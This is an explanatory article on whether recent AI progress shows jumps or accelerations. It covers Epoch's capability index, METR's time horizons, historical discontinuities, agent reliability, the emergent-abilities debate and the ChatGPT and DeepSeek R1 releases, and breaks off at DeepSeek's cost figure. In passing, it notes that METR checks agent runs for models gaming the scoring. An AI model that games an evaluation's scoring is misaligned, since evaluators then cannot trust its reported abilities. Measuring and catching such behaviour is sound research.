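# Turning points in recent AI progress: which developments observers name, and what the evidence shows

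## What do people mean by a turning point in AI?

A turning point in artificial intelligence (AI) is a development that an observer thinks divides the field's progress into a before and an after. Most of the recent candidates concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. These models have improved on a wide range of tests since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but people who follow them disagree about when the pattern of improvement changed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that progress inside Anthropic had run at nearly double its earlier speed since October 2025, according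 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes but doubts a third reading, in which progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, and continued at the same rate as before.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Epoch and METR describe a rate of progress, while the Mythos reading describes a level of capability. METR's figure also covers models that Anthropic had not released.

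### Four meanings

On a chart of AI ability over time, steady progress is a straight line that rises $b$ points a year. A *level jump* lifts the line once, by $J$ points, after which it climbs at the old rate, so the chart shows a step with parallel lines on either side. A *change of pace* bends the line, without a step, at a date statisticians call a breakpoint. From then on, the line climbs faster, at $b + c$ points a year.

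The difference between a jump and a change of pace matters a lot for forecasting. If the old rate of progress was $b$ points a year, a one-time jump of $J$ points puts the field $J/b$ years ahead of its old schedule, and that lead stays the same. If the rate instead rises by $c$ points a year, the lead keeps growing and reaches $(c/b)\,t$ years after $t$ years. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year. A ten-point jump puts the field one year ahead, and it is still one year ahead a decade later. Doubling the pace puts the field one year ahead after one year and ten years ahead after a decade.

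The first model or two after the break can look the same in both cases. Only a series of later releases can show which one occurred, so a claim about a turning point a few months ago deserves less weight than a claim about one in 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its work on detecting accelerations assumed a single breakpoint, although a real acceleration might be gradual.

A *threshold effect* may not show on the ability chart. The model that causes it is only slightly more able than its predecessor, in line with the existing trend, but it is much more useful. For example, a programmer who had to check every line may start handing over whole jobs once errors become rare enough. An *attention event* doesn't change the ability trend either. It is a jump in the number of users, press coverage or share prices, often because a company has put something that specialists already knew about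 into a product anyone can try.

One release can be several kinds of turning point at once, and people who say everything changed in a given month seldom specify which kind they mean.

Nearly all the claims use some of the same terms. A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developer has trained, by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning), to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Some uses of the term are looser. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads, writes, runs and corrects code in a loop, with little human input between steps. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A better harness can raise a system's score without any change to the model, so a higher score does not always mean a better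 model.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. When every leading model scores close to 100%, or close to zero, the benchmark can no longer rank them. No single test has stayed informative from ChatGPT's first release to the models of 2026, which limits the use of benchmarks for measuring long-run progress.

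The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. It joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, by using the places where they overlap. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B help to fix how hard A and C are relative to each other. The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, applied it to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

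$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability can therefore produce a gradual rise on one benchmark and a sudden jump on another, so there is good reason to distrust any turning point identified from a single benchmark.

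Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone. Many different scales fit those scores equally well. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves each expected score unchanged, and so does adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties. Epoch therefore chooses a scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 155 is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score. Ratios between rates of progress, however, are the same on any of these scales. If the best score rises by 6 points a year and later by 14, progress on the index has more than doubled in speed, whatever scale Epoch had chosen. As a rough guide to the size of a point, Epoch estimated at the index's launch that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the other main measure.

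Single releases are hard to judge on this scale because the gap between successive record-holders is often much smaller than the uncertainty about each score. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (90% interval about 159 to 165) and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (about 159 to 166). A lasting change in slope over a dozen models is easier to establish than a jump at any one of them.

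Epoch treats a gain from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to a gain from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. He argues that benchmarks can rank models, but that the same difference in score may reflect a larger difference in real ability at one point on the scale than at another. If he is right, a bend in the trend line could come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress. The best available check is whether the same bend appears on measures built in different ways. That check is only partial here, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs, so the two measures are not fully independent.

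### Time horizons

METR's measure uses a familiar unit, the working time of a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a set of self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times (an average that very long times distort less than they would an ordinary one) becomes the length of the task. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an estimate. It then puts an AI model in a harness, runs it six times on each task, and checks the runs for cases in which the model gamed the scoring. Finally it fits a curve that relates the probability of success, $p$,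 to the human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The curve falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time at $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is $h / 4^{1/\beta}$. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon on METR's early data, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about half an hour.

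Both readings come from one fitted curve with only two parameters, so they are not independent evidence. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the measure's limits that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on the long tasks it solves a fifth of the time, because the improvement flattens the curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the job, like a freelance contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the code would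 be quicker.

In the original figures, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with hints of a faster trend from 2024. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the value by the same amount, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

Equal multiples of an AI time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. In that analysis, difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the tenfold gain from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than the tenfold gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A modest improvement that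 carried models through the easier range would look like a sudden acceleration on METR's chart.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in mid-2026. METR (2026) also reported in March that results were becoming more sensitive to choices of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. An error that inflates recent results more than earlier ones can make steady progress look like acceleration.

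In November, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Time horizons measured on tasks that a computer can mark should not be used to judge ability at such open-ended work.

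### Jumps in years of progress

The strictest existing definition of a jump comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI. Since it wanted to know how often technology leaps ahead of its own trend, it needed a measure that would work equally well for ships, bridges and explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which a development arrived early:

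$$\text{years early} = \frac{\text{progress since the last data point}}{\text{past rate per year}} - \text{years since the last data point}$$

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed makes it a 95-year jump. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large one. It adds "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

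*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises results for 37 trends (other passages count 38) and reports ten events that produced large and robust jumps, the starkest being the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, which AI Impacts estimates was about seven thousand years of progress at once. Whether a development counts as a jump depends on the measure, since the group found no clear advance in cost per unit of explosive power, though its evidence for this was weak.

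Whether a development counts as a turning point also depends on the curve the analyst fits to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic curve that warship sizes had been following.

Some of the ten cases fit other meanings of "turning point" just as well. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is an example of a threshold. It averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range gradually since 1903, but those gains didn't affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so many years of progress showed up in the record in one day. In superconductors, materials that carry electricity without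 resistance, a discovery in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The wider family of materials it belonged to also raised the rate of progress, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace noticed that jumps and changes of pace often occurred together. Of the trends she studied, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a real jump is some evidence of faster progress to come.

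AI Impacts (2019) found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it examined. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching the web for abrupt-looking graphs, and followed no formal procedure in choosing among them. The group acknowledges that it went looking for jumps, so the 32% is only a loose upper bound on how often they occur.

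A later forum analysis tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them had undergone a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. From this he estimated a base rate of roughly 10% per technology over its whole history, or about 0.1% a year. The sample is fairer, but he based his judgements mostly on encyclopaedia entries. He then raised the chance for AI to about 30%, and said he had no principled method for doing so. Both investigations suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, though neither supports a precise number.

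AI Impacts also examined two cases from AI. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, though that trend was based on only two years of results. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

Such verdicts are less informative about modern AI than they appear, because ten years is a very long time in a field that moves this fast. With time horizons doubling every seven months, a model ten years ahead of trend would be 17 doublings ahead, and its horizon would be about 145,000 times the expected one. When one-hour tasks would be expected, the model would manage tasks that take a person some 70 years of full-time work. The ten-year threshold suits technologies that advanced more slowly, such as pyramids and steamships, but measuring a jump by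 how far it is ahead of trend still works well for AI if the unit is months. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, was about six months ahead of the ECI trend for non-reasoning models.

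## Why can steady progress feel sudden?

Most useful jobs take many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole job. A steady fall in a model's error rate can therefore lead to an abrupt change in how people use it. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, wrote in January that models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

### A job of fifty steps

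If an agent has to get 50 steps right and each step succeeds with probability $p$, it finishes the job with probability $p^{50}$. That is 36% if each step is 98% reliable, 61% at 99% and 78% at 99.5%.

The agent's user has a choice. The job takes her 60 minutes by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and if the agent has failed, she does the job by hand after all. On average, delegating will cost her

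$$30 + 60\,(1 - p^{50}) \text{ minutes.}$$

At 98% reliability per step, that comes to 68 minutes, so she is better off doing the job herself. At 99% it comes to 54 minutes, and delegating saves her time. She breaks even when the agent succeeds half the time, because she spends 30 minutes for a chance to save 60. That takes about 98.6% reliability per step.

The table follows the same agent as its error rate halves three times.

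| Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing the job | Expected time if she delegates | Longest job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 82 minutes | 17 steps |
| 2 | 36% | 68 minutes | 34 steps |
| 1 | 61% | 54 minutes | 69 steps |
| 0.5 | 78% | 43 minutes | 138 steps |

The expected time in the table falls steadily, by 14 minutes, then 14, then 10, but her behaviour changes abruptly. She delegates none of these jobs at two errors per hundred steps and all of them at one. Other people's jobs have different break-even points, so the switch should be more gradual across a whole profession, unless many people do similar work or try the same new model at once.

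The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest job that an agent completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. When errors are already rare, halving them doubles this length. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short tasks can give the impression that progress is slowing, because a model that goes from 99% to 99.5% on such a test has hardly moved, even though it can now complete jobs twice as long.

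People who use the same models differently will therefore disagree about how much they are improving. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants fewer errors in each interval. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so each new model eventually makes less difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest job she can at a tolerable risk of failure, and the jobs she can hand over keep getting longer.

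### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, always at the same rate, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents sometimes do repair their mistakes. An agent that is 98% reliable at each step but catches and fixes half its errors is effectively 99% reliable, so it would finish 61% of the 50-step jobs. When METR's researchers read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they noticed that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked.

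A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they first tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs when it had to answer without writing out its working. The researchers then altered the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more often models made mistakes at turn 100. Larger models still had this problem, but the reasoning models they tested did not, and removing earlier turns from the record reduced it in the others.

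Adding reasoning to a model, or using a harness that trims the record, can therefore lengthen the jobs the model completes by more than its single-step accuracy would suggest. In a version of the test where the model had to add up many words in one go, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six when it answered directly, while its reasoning version, R1, handled over 100.

Jobs also differ in difficulty, which makes the real curve of success against job length flatter than the formula predicts. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a constant failure rate would make an agent's 80% time horizon about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR measured a quarter or less. One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a job. Ord, who had proposed the constant rate, later adopted this view, according to *Within-task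 hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao proves that the curve cannot support it, because a mixture of easy and hard jobs, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve.

Repeated runs of one task are more informative, though Zhao's own test of them depends on assumptions that the data can't verify. In METR's older data, the test gives evidence against a falling risk for five leading models. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. More important for users, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a user will probably see particular jobs go from nearly always failing to nearly always working, rather than all her jobs rising gradually from a 36% success rate to 61%. That will feel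 more sudden than the table suggests.

The delegation example also assumes that she catches every failure and that, at worst, a failure means she has to do the job by hand. An agent that deletes the wrong files does much more harm than that. Where actions are irreversible, a cap on the risk of failure can rule out every available model, as it did in *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) for tool-using tasks of more than about nine steps. People will start delegating such work later, if at all, or someone will need to confirm the dangerous steps.

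### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about a similar question, whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. They compared models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training operations, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with around $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, and models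 trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better.

Another of their cases shows how hard such a rise was to foresee. When shown a single example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much training.

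Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring could partly explain abrupt rises in performance. If only an exactly right answer counts, the score doesn't show gradual progress toward it. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because abrupt rises also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability mainly to how answers are scored. The mathematics is the same as for the 50-step job. If a model gets each digit of an $L$-digit answer right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability about $p^L$, while the average number of wrong digits is about $L(1-p)$. For a five-digit answer, raising $p$ from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of exact answers from 3% to 33% to 77%. Over the same range, the average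 number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in proportion to the error rate per digit. A chart of exact answers against model size can therefore stay flat for a long stretch and then climb steeply, even though the model has improved smoothly.

They tested this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the models showed the familiar leap on answers four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many pieces of text would have to change to make each answer right, and the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a short test. With enough questions, even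 the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, to study models its researchers couldn't run themselves. Over 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing mark for multiple-choice questions. Rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gave each option, made LaMDA's jumps in performance disappear. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

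Wei replied the same year, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people asking for 15 + 23 want 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he argued that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and not very useful. He also pointed out that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't show that all tasks improve smoothly. On a task of transliterating text from the phonetic alphabet, even the continuous measure had a large kink.

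Smooth measures can also fail to capture the ability being studied. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with two models that ignore the question. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always assigns 100% probability to the same option has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A gradual improvement of this kind would not be evidence that the ability itself had grown gradually.

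*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many reported jumps but wrong about some, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and inside models during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed small language models (14 million to 410 million parameters) through training, with ten random starting points for each size. In a task that required continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model gave the correct next number stayed tiny, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came as the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers transplanted the new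 attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

The timing of these leaps was partly random. Larger models made them earlier on average, but some small models never made them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a related result for models trained on addition and then tested on longer sums than those in their training. Their scores fell into a high group and a low group, so a chart with one model per size could look smooth or abrupt depending on the models' random starting points. A developer usually trains only one model of the largest size, so it may mistake a lucky run for an effect of scale.

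Average scores can also hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse before they got better, while results on easy ones improved, dipped and improved again. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once results on easy questions began to improve for the second time.

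These studies concern leaps within a single training run or between models of different sizes, mostly small or old ones. They show that real leaps in particular skills can occur, but not that a whole commercial model leaps from one release to the next. A commercial model's usefulness depends on thousands of skills, and if they arrive at different times, the sudden gains would tend to average out.

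Wei had left open whether smooth measures on small models could predict when a large model would start to succeed. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues give a partly positive answer. They made tests easier by degrees, for example by showing models a worked solution with some of the words hidden, so that even weak models scored above zero. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and giving a model more help had much the same effect as making it larger. In their most detailed case, school mathematics problems, the help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each word the weaker one chose. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, they forecast the unaided accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while ordinary extrapolation was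 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the typical forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is good evidence that some apparently unpredictable jumps were predictable. The method requires an existing test, and either worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. For many real jobs, nobody knows in advance which simpler abilities they require, as Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out. The same post compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly.

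If she has to clear the hurdle, the second measure matters more. A bookkeeper can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one fatal error doesn't run. For these users, the steep part of the exact-answer curve marks a real change in how useful a model is, even if the other curve is smooth. Someone who wants a rough draft to rewrite can use a partly right answer, and will have seen the same models improve gradually. The smooth curve is the better guide to whether AI research itself has sped up.

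### Releases, tools and memory

Steady progress can also feel sudden because of how people encounter new models. Developers improve their systems continuously but release them only occasionally, and competitors sometimes release within weeks of each other. If time horizons double every seven months, someone who tries a new model every two months finds that each one handles tasks about a fifth longer than the last. Someone who returns after 14 months finds that models handle tasks four times as long, and may well remember a single big change. Someone who switches from a weak free model to the best paid one can have the same experience in an afternoon, even if the better model came out long before.

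A better harness can make delegation worthwhile for a user even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the agent in the delegation example stays at 98% reliability per step, but new software runs the checks automatically and cuts the user's share of the work from 30 minutes to 20. Her expected time falls from 68 minutes to 58, so delegating is now faster than doing the task herself. If the software arrived together with a new model, she would probably credit the model. Running the old model in the new harness would show whether she was right, but few users have a reason to do that.

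Finding out what a model can do also takes free time. A programmer with a deadline tends to stick to methods she knows, and may first give a model a whole job during a holiday. If her colleagues have the same weeks off, many of them will discover what the model can do at about the same time, even if it became good enough months earlier.

Luck also affects when people think an agent improved. If an agent finishes 61% of jobs and two users each try it on one, they will get opposite results almost half the time. The user whose trial fails may not come back for months, and when she does, she is likely to date the improvement to her return. In hindsight, someone who now relies on an agent sees the first big job that worked as the start of the change and earlier successes as flukes. Logs of how many jobs people handed over each week are better evidence than memory, though they record a change in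 habits, which can come well after the change in the model.

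## Why are ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 remembered as turning points?

ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 model each gave a large audience something that specialists already had. Developers had been using models from the same GPT-3.5 series for eight months when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Investors sold shares in the chipmaker Nvidia over R1 in January 2025, a month after the cost figure that alarmed them became public. Neither release led to an obvious jump in Epoch AI's capability scores, shown here from an edition with data up to December 2025.

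| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80–112 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 130–140 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 135–141 |

### ChatGPT

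In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, its model trained to follow written instructions, and said it had used the same methods for both. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The main change was the addition of sample conversations. Human trainers wrote them, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot towards replies that the second model scored highly.

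On Epoch's index, the big gain came before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5 scored 14 points above InstructGPT in March 2022, though their uncertainty intervals overlap. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat-tuned successor, scored 117.2, so chat training doesn't seem to have raised general ability.

Some researchers were unimpressed by ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that its techniques were not particularly innovative and that other companies had similar technology. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* pointed to DeepMind's Sparrow, a rival that also learned from human feedback and, unlike ChatGPT, could look things up on the internet. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT an early demo, and the company warned in its launch post that the chatbot made up plausible answers, used too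 many words and could change its answer when a user rephrased the question.

ChatGPT's format and price were new. OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 models through its API, a paid service for developers who connect a model to their own software. ChatGPT was a web page where anyone with an account could type a question for free and ask follow-ups. Altman announced that it had reached a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, and by late 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 800 million weekly users.

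One could argue that ChatGPT was a threshold effect instead, because the chat format made an existing model far easier to use. OpenAI's post gives a supporting example. When asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then answered the question as a hypothetical. A beginner gets much more from a system that catches false premises and lets them correct a bad answer in the next message, even if the underlying model has no more information than before.

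We can't tell from the launch how much the chat format mattered, because OpenAI changed the format, price and access at the same time. The closest comparison is text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released to developers the same week. VentureBeat reported that it was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It attracted far less public interest, but it lacked both the chat page and free access. ChatGPT is best described as an "attention event", though being easier to use probably helped it keep users. It may also have indirectly sped up later progress by drawing money into AI, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of better models.

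### GPT-4 and the year without a new leader

GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was the larger advance in ability. It scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5 and led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI found that no later model led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

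How long a lead lasts depends on the competition as well as the size of the advance. In 2023 few companies could train a model of GPT-4's size, so a modest jump could have stayed unbeaten for longer than a bigger one would in 2026. The end date is also a little arbitrary, because Epoch counts any higher estimate as a new leader, and Claude 3 Opus was only 0.8 points ahead, with an interval about 13 points wide.

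A straight line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus gives a rough measure of the jump. The line rises about 4 points a year, and GPT-4 sits 3 points above it, or about nine months ahead. This method is biased towards finding a jump, because the line ends just as the long wait for a better model ends. Scores from this period are also noisy. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4 points below the March version, enough to cancel the whole lead. GPT-4 is still a better candidate for a level jump than ChatGPT, but the evidence for one is weak.

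### What was new in DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an AI company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model built on V3, a language model DeepSeek had published on 26 December. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI compared R1 with o1 on the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek had given both scores, and o1 won six. Because companies tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own models do well, he expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, and R1 did score 3 points lower on the index. R1 never set a record, but it was ahead of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier.

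The price difference was much larger. DeepSeek charged \$2.20 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output, against \$60 for o1. Erdil attributed this mainly to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell near cost. R1 wasn't the first cheap reasoning model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month earlier, at a lower price, and that it had caused little excitement. They thought it was about as good as R1. Epoch's index puts the January version of Google's model 3 points below R1, which is within the uncertainty. Google's model was probably a little weaker, but close enough that the difference in publicity is surprising.

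R1 was also open in ways that o1 and Google's model were not. DeepSeek published its weights (the model's parameters), so anyone could download and run it. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, the permissive MIT licence covered both the weights and the model's outputs, so others could use the outputs to train their own models. Users could also read R1's full reasoning. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* noted that some people found the reasoning more useful than the final answer, because it showed them where the model had gone wrong.

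DeepSeek also published its method. The model tries each question many times. Simple checks, such as running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one, determine the reward for each attempt, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. DeepSeek first applied this reinforcement learning directly to V3. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then started again, training first on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then with more reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on both reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with a round to make it helpful and harmless.

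Training smaller models on R1's output cost even less. DeepSeek fine-tuned some on about 800,000 samples, many of them R1's written reasoning, and they became reasoning models without going through reinforcement learning. This was probably the most useful part of the release for other developers, who had seen from OpenAI's work that reasoning models were possible and could now learn from DeepSeek how to build one.

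### The six-million-dollar figure

Most of the headlines were about cost. The number came from V3, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how DeepSeek calculated it:

$$2.788 \text{ million GPU hours} \times \$2 \text{ per hour} = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

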